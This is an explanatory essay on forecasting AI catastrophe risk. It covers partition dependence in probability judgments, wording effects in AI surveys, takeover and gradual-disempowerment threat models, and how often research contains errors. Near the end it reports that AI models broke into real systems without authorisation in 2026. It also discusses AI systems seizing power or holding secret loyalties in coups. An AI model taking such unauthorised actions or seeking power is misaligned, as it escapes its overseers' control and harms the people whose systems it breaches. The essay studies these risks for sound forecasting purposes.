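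He might also decide that the newly noticed failures are less dangerous than the old ones, because most other AI systems would still be aligned and could help stop a rogue one. If a shutdown and ban had failed and AI would then defeat humanity in 40% of those cases instead of 80%, the risk on both lists is 6.3%.

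## Testing whether the grouping of possibilities drives the numbers

Before assigning probabilities, a forecaster has to divide the possibilities into a set of categories, called a partition. One partition of the causes of a global catastrophe is "AI takeover" and "anything else". A longer one might also name nuclear war, pandemics and several other causes. The probability of AI takeover should be the same with both, because naming the other causes changes nothing about AI. In experiments, people's answers usually change with the partition, an effect psychologists call partition dependence.

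*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, by Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, gives an explanation. People start by giving every category an equal share, then adjust towards what they know about the categories, but they don't adjust far enough. The starting point is 50% with two categories and 14% with seven. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judgment as a mixture of the two influences, which one can write as

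judged probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × 1/n

Here n is the number of categories, "belief" is the answer the person would give if the partition had no effect, and w is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. The partition has no effect when w is zero, and the answer depends only on the number of categories when w is one.

### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that groups the things that could go wrong with a system. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Some college students saw the full tree, and others saw one with three of the named branches missing. Both groups estimated how many of every 100 failures to start came from each branch they saw. The researchers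 told both groups that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

Anyone who noticed what was missing from the tree should have moved its share into "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports how much of that share people moved, both in the original experiment and in a repeat with professional mechanics. The correct figures below come from the answers of 93 students and 13 mechanics who saw the full tree.

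| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have become | What it became |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The missing share went mostly to the branches that were still visible. In the first group of students, the battery's share of failures rose from 26% to 43% and the fuel system's from 19% to 31%.

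Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. But in their data, the mechanics raised the probability they gave to "other" about 41% of the way to where it should have been, compared with 16% for students with the same tree. The groups of mechanics were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still adjusted too little.

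A second study matters more for estimates of total risk, because people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. A short list of causes can therefore lower the estimate of total risk as well as distort the shares. Conversely, Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting one branch into two made that set of problems seem more important.

The pull towards equal shares can't explain all of this. With equal shares, the three branches that were later removed and "other" would together get four sevenths of the total (57%) in the full tree, and "other" alone would get a quarter in the shortened tree. So if the students had started from equal shares and made no adjustment, the share would have fallen by 32 percentage points. Adjustment should have made the fall smaller, and these students clearly did adjust, since they gave the battery almost four times as much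 as the engine. Yet the share fell by 33 points, from 46.8% to 14.0%. They probably also forgot some of the causes that the diagram didn't show. Fox and Clemen argue that forgetting can't explain all partition dependence either.

### Support theory

*Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, starts from the idea that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

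P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose a driver is wondering whether a flat battery or something else has stopped the car, and each description has a support of 3. The driver gives the battery a probability of 3/6, or 50%. Changing "something else" to "the fuel, the ignition, the starter or anything else" might raise the support for that alternative to 6 by reminding the driver of specific causes. The battery's probability then falls to 3/9, or 33%, though the driver has learned nothing new about the car.

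Replacing a broad category with a list of its parts is called unpacking. The theory's central claim is that a category gets at most as much support as its parts get in total:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Unpacking a hypothesis therefore raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it. Tversky and Koehler report experimental evidence for both predictions. They also found that the overshoot is larger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies, and larger when the evidence fits several hypotheses at once. The students with the fault tree were judging frequencies, so the effect should have been relatively hard to detect in that experiment.

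Under the formula, P(A rather than B) and P(B rather than A) always add up to 100%, whatever the support values are. Checking that the chances of disaster and safety add up to 100% therefore doesn't show whether they depend heavily on how the forecaster described the two outcomes.

Rottenstreich and Tversky extended the theory in 1997 by separating two comparisons that the original claim had combined. One is between a broad category and a single question that names its parts. The other is between that question and separate questions about each part. They proposed that support can rise at both points:

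s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

A forecaster who estimates the probabilities of six causes of catastrophe separately and adds them up may get a higher total than one who answers a single question that lists all six.

The first inequality doesn't always hold, because the choice of examples matters. In a 2004 study by Sloman and colleagues, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from "disease", although the two descriptions mean the same thing. The atypical examples seem to draw attention away from heart disease and cancer, which kill far more people. Someone who unpacks "AI takeover" into "AI takeover using self-copying nanomachines, or by any other means" may likewise give a lower estimate than they would for the short description. More detail doesn't reliably raise the estimate, so correcting for unpacking requires checking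 which examples are listed.

### Experts, replications and markets

Across five studies, Fox and Clemen found partition dependence for separate events and for continuous quantities. The bias shrank as people's knowledge of the subject grew. In the last study, leading experts in decision analysis, whose profession includes drawing up categories of possibilities for other people, also showed the bias.

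Fox had also shown the effect in 2003, with Yuval Rottenstreich, by changing only the wording of a question. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, it will or it won't, while asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven, one for each day. For the probability questions, the original groups had 20 to 53 people each. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated several of the studies with 603 Americans recruited online, about half of whom saw each wording.

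The last column of the table applies the formula for w to the difference between the two average answers.

| Question | Equal shares under each wording | Median answers | Average answers | Implied pull (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Sunday the hottest day? | 50% or 14% | 24% and 15% | 31.9% and 26.7% | 15% |
| Sports, seven possible outcomes | 50% or 14% | 20% and 15% | 27.7% and 25.1% | 8% |
| Business, thirty possible outcomes | 50% or 3% | 10% and 5% | 19.8% and 18.0% | 4% |
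| Second weather question | 50% or 71% | 60% and 71% | 56.8% and 66.9% | 47% |
| Will a candidate get the job? | 50% or 10% | 70% and 50% | 59.9% and 47.5% | 31% |

Ding and Feldman consider this a mostly successful replication, with smaller effects than the original. For the job question, the gap between the average answers was 0.40 times the typical spread of answers, close to the original 0.47. For the second weather question, it was 0.48, down from 0.87. The three questions in the first study had a combined effect of 0.55 in the original. In the replication, their separate effects were 0.25, 0.15 and 0.08, and the smallest, for the business question, could easily be due to chance.

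In the second weather question, the wording with more categories gives the higher equal share, five days out of seven. Answers were also higher with that wording, so the effect isn't simply that mentioning many possibilities makes people give lower numbers. In the job question, people had read part of a letter of recommendation, but the wording still affected their answers despite this relevant evidence. Their answers also passed the check described above. In nine of ten comparisons, the average chances given for an event happening and not happening added up to about 100%.

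One part of the replication failed. In the original, participants chose between a safe payment and a larger one that depended on an uncertain event, and 23% took the gamble when the wording suggested two possibilities, compared with 11% when it suggested many. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%. A wording that shifts people's stated probabilities doesn't necessarily shift what they do. Ding and Feldman also describe two attempts to replicate a related study, in which people tended to spread their choices of sweets across the bowls. One attempt failed, and the other, in which Feldman took part, succeeded.

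People might be more careful when money is at stake and other traders can profit from their mistakes. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, tested this in prediction markets, where people trade claims that pay out if an event happens. In one experiment, described in Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, some volunteers traded separate claims on the Miami Heat basketball team winning 4 to 7 and 8 to 11 playoff games. Others traded a single claim on 4 to 11 games. The two separate prices added up to more than the single price.

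The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, reports that the separate prices in the first laboratory experiment exceeded the combined price by an average of 27 percentage points for financial events, 23 for sport and 15 for the weather. It also reports median gaps in the traders' stated beliefs of 20 points for basketball and 15 for the World Cup in the experiment with the Heat. Gaps this large would matter in most estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, and trading didn't remove them.

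Sonnemann and colleagues also found the effect outside the laboratory, in 153 markets that Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs ran on economic statistics, and in 6.3 million starts by racehorses between 1992 and 2001. Bettors rated long shots as likelier to win when fewer horses were running, as a pull towards equal shares would predict. But more rivals mean more horses that might beat a weak one, so Caltech's claim that a weak horse's true chance of winning doesn't depend on the number of rivals can't be right in general. The racing data are therefore weaker evidence than the experiments, in which the event was the same and only the categories differed.

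### Two questions about human-level AI

The wording of a question is well known to have a large effect on AI forecasts. AI Impacts, a research project, surveys AI researchers and asks some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built that do the work better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered.

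| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

The forecast date for machines doing every occupation is 69 years after the date for every task. But occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. The gap was 104 years in 2022, when 738 researchers took part. It narrowed because the forecast for occupations moved 48 years earlier, while the forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier.

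*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the gap as evidence of strong framing effects in expert surveys. But it describes the first question as one about machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That milestone would be much easier than automating every occupation, so a long gap would be reasonable. The gap is puzzling only under the definitions that AI Impacts gives.

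Partition dependence is one possible explanation. "Every task" is a single abstract description, while "every occupation" makes people think of particular jobs such as surgeon, judge or nurse. Full automation requires automating all of them, so each job that comes to mind could by itself lead someone to give a later date.

The gap has other possible explanations. Respondents may have interpreted "automation of labor" as a question about when employers will replace people, which depends on laws, costs and customers' preferences, even though the definition asks only what machines could do. They may think some jobs are more than a list of tasks. They may also have overlooked the word "every" in the first question and pictured a very capable machine. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to notice the conflict, but differences between two large groups drawn from the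 same survey are unlikely to account for 69 years. The two results are strong evidence that wording matters, but weaker evidence that the number of categories caused the gap.

AI Impacts also varies the form of its timing questions. It asks some people for the year by which a milestone has a given probability of happening, and others for the probability that it happens by a given year. If people lean towards 50% when a question offers two outcomes, "by then" and "not by then", the second form should give probabilities that are too high for very early dates and too low for very late ones.

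These choices can directly affect a chain estimate. Carlsmith's first premise was that advanced AI systems would be feasible by 2070. Someone looking for outside evidence on this premise might turn to the survey, although his definition differs from both of the survey's. The answers about tasks would suggest a chance above 50% by that year, while the answers about occupations would suggest one below 50%.

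### Dividing one catastrophe in two ways

Suppose a forecaster assumes that a global catastrophe will happen this century and asks what will cause it. The second column below shows her beliefs before the partition affects them. Her pull towards equal shares is 30%, about the same as in the question about the job candidate. All the beliefs are illustrative.

| Cause | Belief | Answer with two categories | Answer with seven categories |
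|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 20% | 29% | 18.3% |
| Engineered pandemic | 25% | | 21.8% |
| Nuclear war | 15% | | 14.8% |
| Deliberate misuse of AI | 10% | | 11.3% |
| Climate change | 10% | | 11.3% |
| Asteroid or volcanic eruption | 2% | | 5.7% |
| Other | 18% | | 16.9% |
| Everything except AI takeover | 80% | 71% | 81.7% |

With two categories, AI takeover gets 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50%, or 29%. With seven, it gets 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 14.3%, or 18.3%. If she puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 10%, her estimate of the risk from AI takeover is 2.9% with the short list and 1.8% with the long one. The real difference could be larger, because with the short list she may also forget some causes that "other" should include, as the students did with the car.

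The long list has its own distortion. It nearly triples the share of asteroids and eruptions, because equal shares are furthest from the truth for the rarest causes. A forecaster who adds unlikely causes for the sake of completeness will tend to give them too much weight, and the likely causes will lose some of theirs. (Which AI routes belong on such a list, and how much probability "other" deserves, are separate questions.)

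The categories affect the total risk when she judges each cause in its own yes-or-no question, because equal shares are then 50% every time. Suppose she believes that six causes each have a 1% chance of producing a catastrophe, and that only one of them can happen. Suppose also that her pull toward equal shares is 4%, the weakest in the replication. If she answers a single question about any catastrophe, she would say about 7.8% instead of 6%. If she answers a separate question about each cause, she would say about 3% each time, and her answers would add up to about 17.8%.

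The same calculation applies to stages 2 and 3 of the five-stage AI estimate, which together give a 91% chance that some alignment method works. Suppose the blogger has a pull of 20% towards even odds. His 30% chance of failure at each stage would then reflect a belief of 25%, since 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% is 30%. At 25% each, the chance of both failures is 6.25%. If someone had asked him in a single question whether every alignment method would fail, he would have said 15%, which is 0.8 × 6.25% + 0.2 × 50%. His overall risk would have been 4.3% instead of 2.6%.

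But here his two-stage answer of 9% is closer to his belief of 6.25% than the single answer of 15%. If two partitions give different answers, at least one answer is off, but the difference doesn't show which. Merging the stages could still be right for the reason Harms gave, that they rely on many of the same methods.

### Ways to reduce the effect

The simplest test is to estimate the same event with at least two partitions. Different people should answer each version where possible, because someone who has just said 29% may repeat it to be consistent. Evidence that fresh respondents give a better test is modest. In Ding and Feldman's study, people who answered the business question first gave averages of 21.9% and 13.9% under the two wordings, while those who had already answered other questions showed almost no difference. Only one of two statistical tests passed the study's strict threshold,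 and Ding and Feldman concluded that the order probably mattered very little. A forecaster working alone can at least leave some days between the versions.

Averaging the answers from several lists makes the result less dependent on any one of them. In the example, the average of 29% and 18.3% is 23.6%, which is closer to the forecaster's belief of 20% than the short list's answer but further from it than the long list's. Averaging replaces one set of equal shares with a mixture of several, so the result still depends on which lists someone chose to include. Averaging works best when some lists push the answer up and others push it down. Three long lists in which AI takeover is a single item would all push a belief of 20% in the same direction, and their average would look more reliable than it is.

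With two partitions, one can also use the formula to remove the pull. The two answers differ by 10.7 percentage points and the equal shares by 35.7, so w is 10.7/35.7, or 30%. Subtracting 0.3 × 50% from 29% and dividing by 0.7 recovers the belief of 20%. A related approach is to subtract the judgment for one cause from the judgment for another on the same list. The equal-shares term is the same for both, so it cancels.

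This correction requires the pull to be the same for both partitions, and it magnifies small errors. Answers of 30% and 20% imply a belief of 22%, but if the second answer is 15%, the implied belief falls to 15.5%. The replication also found pulls from 4% to 47%, so a value of w taken from one question can't safely correct another. In the students' fault-tree answers, forgotten causes had added to the effect, so the correction would require an impossible w of more than 100%. Such a value is a sign that the short list left out causes the forecaster needs to think about before adjusting any numbers.

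The forecaster can also choose categories that seem about equally likely, so that a pull towards equal shares does little harm. In the example, that would mean moving asteroids and eruptions into "other" and perhaps dividing pandemics by origin. This requires a rough idea of the probabilities, so it works better as a second pass.

Fox and Clemen and *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* both report that knowledge of the subject also reduces the bias, but doesn't eliminate it. The mechanics had seen many cars that wouldn't start. Nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes, so expertise may reduce the bias less for specialists in that field than it does for mechanics.

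## Looking for routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out

A threat model describes one way harm could come about. The five-stage AI estimate follows a single threat model, in which developers build AI systems that could seize power, fail to align them, fail to stop them and lose. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the probability of catastrophe by that route. The estimate counts every other future as safe, including any in which people use an obedient AI to wipe out humanity.

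People can easily drop this qualification when they quote the number. The blogger defines his "p(doom)", a popular shorthand for the chance that AI leads to catastrophe, as the odds that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. Later in the same review, he restates the figure as odds of around one in forty that AI will kill everyone or leave the world outside humanity's hands. That sentence doesn't mention misalignment, though the ones on either side do. Anyone who compares his 2.6% with someone else's p(doom) may be comparing one route with several.

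### Four additions to the five stages

Harms lists four dangers that he thinks the stages miss or handle badly: deliberate misuse, a single hostile system, gradual loss of control, and causes nobody has thought of. Any of these can be added to the 2.6% only if it leads to the outcome that the 2.6% covers. In the version of the stages both men accepted, the outcome is that all humans die or are radically disempowered, at any time up to the very distant future.

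- **Misuse:** The blogger's 8% is for people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, so the outcome matches. The period doesn't, because the 8% covers only the near future. Over the chain's much longer period his figure for misuse should be at least 8%, and his total at least the 10.4% calculated earlier.
- **A single hostile system:** Harms thinks one power-hungry AI might win even if nearly all the others are aligned, for example by threatening to release a weapon that kills all organic life. The outcome matches, but the chain may already include this. Stage 2 succeeds only if there is no existential threat. If the blogger allowed for rare rogue systems when he chose 70%, a separate line would count them twice. If he pictured a typical system, the 70% is too high.
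- **Gradual loss of control:** This matches if the loss is radical and permanent. Harms also mentions people sacrificing their humanity to keep up with machines, which could be a tragedy without being disempowerment.
- **Unknown causes:** These match by definition, but there is no mechanism to judge, and Harms gives no number.

Gradual loss of control could matter most because it can happen even if alignment works. Stages 2 and 3 end safely in 82% of the tree. If 4% of those futures still ended in gradual loss of control, the total risk would rise by 3.3 percentage points, which is more than the whole chain contributes.

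### What AI safety researchers expected

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 answered. The survey told them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and asked how likely each of these scenarios was to be the one that happened:

1. A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of taking over the world.
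2. Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and humanity loses control once the systems are capable enough.
3. AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future.
4. AI makes a war between humans more likely or more destructive.
5. People deliberately misuse AI.
6. Something else happens ("other scenarios").

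The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". (Medians don't have to add up to 100%.) The median respondent gave the first three a combined 50%. A chain about misaligned AI would therefore leave out about half the probability, or more if it doesn't cover the third scenario.

Some respondents described what they meant by "other". Most of these scenarios had no published account, and the rest had received less study than the five on the list. At least a few were variations on the first three, so the 20% overstates the probability outside the named routes.

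The survey also suggests that such lists go out of date quickly. Apart from the first scenario, almost all had become prominent only in about the previous four years, so a list written in 2015 might have contained just one of the five.

The averages hide a lot of disagreement. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The average answers for the named scenarios were all between 15% and 18%, close to the 16.7% that an equal split among six options would give, so the list of options may have shaped the answers. Respondents also leaned slightly towards their own fields. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that people in policy worried more about war and misuse, at roughly 15% against 10%.

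Another problem was the definition of the catastrophe, which included any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this seemed to include a nuclear war that an aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built one. The researchers agreed that they should have been clearer. The respondents all assumed that a catastrophe had happened, so the survey can't show how likely one is.

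In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, who co-wrote the paper on flawed arguments, divides missing causes into two categories. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in ten from unaligned AI, one in 50 from "other" human-made causes, and one in 30 from unforeseen human-made causes. The last two add up to about 5%, half his figure for AI. The "other" category covers dangers that people can already name, so more research could move some of them into categories of their own. He bases the unforeseen estimate partly on history, since scientists asked in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years would have missed most of those in his book. Neither category is specifically about AI, so it would be wrong to simply add the 5% to an estimate of AI risk.

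### The main routes outside the chain

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that needs no hostile act and no sudden jump in AI capabilities. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and buying, and partly because they can't run without people. Pay for work has been around 60% of US GDP for over a century. If AI does the work instead, most people lose their main source of income and with it their influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies and countries that keep people in charge fall behind competitors that hand control to AI.

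Some remedies could make this worse. For example, taxing AI to pay everyone an income would make people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. In the milder version of the scenario, people stay rich but lose their influence; in the more severe one, they can't afford land, energy or food. Either could happen even if every AI system follows its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees an "additional 50% chance" of a gradual handover that ends in extinction.

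Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different ending in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), in which smaller harms from AI weaken society until some event triggers a collapse it can't recover from. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one such path, from widespread AI use to job losses and then to people being unable to pay for basic needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose influence. That assumption could fail if AI damaged economies and governments badly enough to slow its own development, which might give people time to recover.

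Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. Tom Davidson and colleagues argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could replace these people. The AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader or have built-in secret loyalties, or a small group might have sole access to the most powerful systems. Whether such a coup counts as the same outcome depends on how the catastrophe is defined, because a few people would still be in control while nearly everyone else would have lost it, perhaps permanently.

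Misuse of AI could cause a disaster even in the 10% of futures that the tree counts as safe at stage 1, because the person misusing it can supply the goal and the plan, so the AI doesn't have to be capable of deciding to seize power. Terrorist groups, for example, can now recruit only from the few skilled people who support them. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* suggests that this limit would matter less if money could buy the same work from AI, though it judges that such arguments raise the risk "but not massively". AI Impacts also lists accidents, in which people use a destructive technology that AI helped to create and cause a result nobody wanted.

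**War and failures among interacting systems.** Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that aligning each AI system with its owner doesn't prevent conflict if the owners' interests differ. A country with a temporary lead in military AI might attack before losing it, or a rival might strike first to prevent that attack. Even without conflict, systems that share a goal may fail to coordinate, and some may cooperate when they shouldn't, as when pricing programs keep prices high. Errors that are tolerable in one system can build up across a network, and developers who test each system alone may not notice. Many of these failures would fall far short of extinction, so a forecaster who adds this route has to explain how the damage would become worldwide and permanent.

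### Counting each route once

These routes overlap. The blogger's 8% for misuse already includes a permanent coup, so adding another 3% for coups would count them twice. The table gives one possible set of rules for assigning each catastrophe to a single line.

| Route | Overlaps with | Count it here if |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | Coups, gradual disempowerment | AI systems seize control against the wishes of the people directing them |
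| Coup | Misuse, takeover | A small group seizes power and keeps it |
| War | Misuse, interacting systems | Governments or armies fight each other |
| Other misuse | Coups, war | Someone causes the harm on purpose, without a coup or a war |
| Gradual disempowerment | Takeover, interacting systems | People hand over control step by step and nobody seizes it |
| Accidents and interacting systems | War, gradual disempowerment | Nobody intended the disaster, and no line above fits |

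Events listed on separate lines of an estimate can still depend on each other. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control the AI at the same time. According to the commenter, this would make it much easier for misaligned systems to take over. If that is right, a forecaster who adds a line for coups should also raise the estimate for AI takeover.

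The order of events also matters because, as Astral Codex Ten notes, people could cause a disaster with AI before superintelligence arrives. One way to handle this is to put the routes in a fixed order and estimate the risk from each, assuming that no earlier route has caused a catastrophe. With misuse first, the 2.6% for takeover applies only to the remaining 92% of cases, so the combined risk is still 10.4%. The estimate for the third route then applies only to the 89.6% that is left.

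### A test from 2026

Real incidents can show whether a list of dangers was complete. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, acting without authorisation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, another developer, later found that its own models had also breached real systems without authorisation during evaluations.

OpenAI had listed this danger in part in the Preparedness Framework, its main document on severe risks. The framework already set thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities, and the April 2025 version also named "undermining safeguards", which is close to the behaviour, as a research area without a threshold. The rules were weaker for unreleased models, because systems at the "High" level needed safeguards only before release, while those at the top level, "Critical", also needed them during development.

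According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the incident made the company realise its safety assumptions were too weak. On this evidence, OpenAI seems to have underestimated a danger it had partly listed, rather than missed it entirely. But almost any incident fits a broad category such as "cybersecurity" afterwards, so a stricter test is whether OpenAI had named the actor, the setting and the kind of harm in the framework beforehand.

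The incident belongs to stage 4 of the five-stage estimate, the shutdown and worldwide ban. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run in August. This response was much weaker than a worldwide ban, though a worse incident might provoke a stronger one.

### Ways to search

One method is to classify routes to catastrophe by whose actions cause it, whether they act together and whether they mean harm. A small group that means harm could cause a catastrophe through misuse or a coup, one careless developer could cause one through a misaligned system, and thousands of companies that mean no harm could cause gradual disempowerment. Analysts can then look for missing routes among the combinations that have no example.

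A complete set of categories can still leave routes out of the estimate, because a forecaster can include a category such as "many actors, no harm intended" without imagining any scenario that fits it. Adding more categories soon makes the set too large to manage. One reader of the 2020 survey combined three or four settings on each of several dimensions and reported tens of millions of possible futures before ranking any of them.

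Another method is to work backwards from the outcome. Suppose it is 2150 and humanity has permanently lost control. Who or what makes the decisions now, and why can't people regain control? They may be dead, too weak to resist, dependent on systems they can't switch off, or unaware that they have lost anything. The last two answers point towards gradual disempowerment, which a forecaster who starts by imagining a dangerous machine could easily miss.

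Other people will notice gaps that the forecaster misses. After publishing *The main sources of AI risk*, its author added four items, three of which came from readers' comments. Clarke called his *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* a quick attempt and asked for improvements. The survey's respondents leaned towards their own fields, so reviewers should come from several fields, including some outside AI. They should write down their own routes before they see the forecaster's list, because people who see a short list tend to overlook what is missing from it.

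Published lists and incident records can add more routes. One group of researchers extracted 777 risks from 43 documents, which they found by searching the literature, asking authors for suggestions and following references. Many items on a list that long will be causes of the same catastrophe, or harms too small to matter here. For an incident, it helps to ask which line of the estimate would have covered it if the damage had been far worse. If none would have, the estimate probably needs a new line.

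### When to stop

Two reviewers working separately can give a rough idea of how many routes are still missing. Suppose one finds 12 routes, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found two thirds of the first one's routes. If the second reviewer also found two thirds of all the routes, there are about 15 in total. Together the reviewers have found 14, so about one is missing. The estimate assumes that the reviewers search independently and that every route is equally easy to find. Reviewers who have read the same books will tend to find the same routes and miss the same ones, so the true number missing is probably higher.

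How long to search depends partly on the decision at stake. If someone's total is 10.4% and they would act differently above 15%, a new independent route would need a probability of about 5% to change their decision. Once several outside reviewers have suggested only routes with a probability of around 0.1%, it is reasonable to stop looking for a single large one. But fifty routes of that size would also add about 5%, so the forecaster should keep a running total of the small ones instead of dismissing each one.

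## How often careful arguments and calculations contain errors

The 30% chance of argument failure in the earlier examples was only an illustration. To choose P(not-A) for a real estimate, a forecaster can start from how often other careful work turns out to be wrong. Published figures range from 6 in 100,000 to 99%, mainly because they differ in whether they count papers or single numbers within papers, and in whether they include every slip or only findings that didn't hold up.

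### The figures Ord and colleagues used

Ord and colleagues started with retractions, in which journals formally withdraw papers. *How many scientific papers should be retracted?* (Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues, 2007) found 6.3 retractions per 100,000 papers in the biomedical database MEDLINE, and estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on serious flaws, because journals retract a paper only when its flaws are serious and easy to notice.

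*Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* counts 14,717 retractions among 24.5 million papers from 1999 to 2022, or 0.06%. According to *Research integrity within systematic reviews*, the share rose from about 0.05% in 2007 to four times that in 2022. The share also varies between fields. *Surveillance of clinical research integrity in medically assisted reproduction* gives 0.47% for research on infertility, while *Retracted Publications in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery* gives 0.037% for recent papers on the ear, nose and throat. A gap that large probably reflects differences in fraud and scrutiny more than differences in how carefully researchers work.

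Ord and colleagues believed that most retractions were due to honest mistakes, citing a figure of 62% for 1982 to 2002. A later analysis of 2,047 retracted papers, described in Scientific American's *Misconduct and not error is the source of most retracted papers*, attributed about 67% to misconduct and 21% to error. If 21% is right, honest error leads to little more than one retraction per 10,000 papers. Retraction rates are a poor guide to P(not-A) because they include a lot of fraud, which is not the main worry with most risk estimates, and leave out every mistake that nobody noticed.

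Ord and colleagues used hospital drug errors to estimate how often people miscalculate. In the median study, about 5% of drug administrations involved an error in the drug chart, and 15% to 40% of those errors were in the dose. The dose was therefore wrong in roughly 1% to 2% of administrations, even though hospital staff know that lives are at stake. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, so Ord and colleagues suggested a rate of one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations.

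Audits have found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets, which is compatible with a low error rate per calculation. In a spreadsheet with 1,000 formulas, an error rate of about 0.2% per formula gives an 88% chance of at least one error.

In *Incongruence between test statistics and P values in medical papers*, García-Berthou and Alcaraz (2004) recalculated p-values from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* and found that about 11% didn't match the other numbers reported with them. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 5%. Only one of 27 wrong p-values made a significant result non-significant.

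The same paper contained a worse mistake of its own. It reported that the last digits of statistics in *Nature* were unevenly spread, which suggested careless rounding. *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests* (Jeng, 2006) showed that this finding came from applying a test for continuous quantities to whole digits. Valid tests found no significant unevenness. The original paper had attracted wide press attention and led to new statistical guidelines at the *Nature* journals, but its error went unnoticed for two years. The 11% figure still holds, though Jeng points out that many of the mismatches were minor. Three of the 21 in *Nature* came from a single three-row table.

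### Larger checks

Newer projects have checked far more papers. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* recalculated the p-values in 16,695 articles. In *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026), teams reran the analyses of 110 articles from leading journals, inspected the code and tried other reasonable methods on the same data.

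The SCORE programme covered the social and behavioural sciences more broadly. Independent analysts reanalysed the data from 100 papers, and other teams tested the findings of 164 papers on new data (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-5 to search 2,500 AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid proofs and tables that contradict the text.

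| Field and years of publication | Rate | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 1985–2013 | 9.7% | p-values that don't match the numbers reported with them |
| | 49.6% | articles with at least one such p-value |
| | 12.9% | articles with at least one mismatch that changes whether a result is significant |
| Economics and political science, 2022–2023 | about 25% | articles with coding errors |
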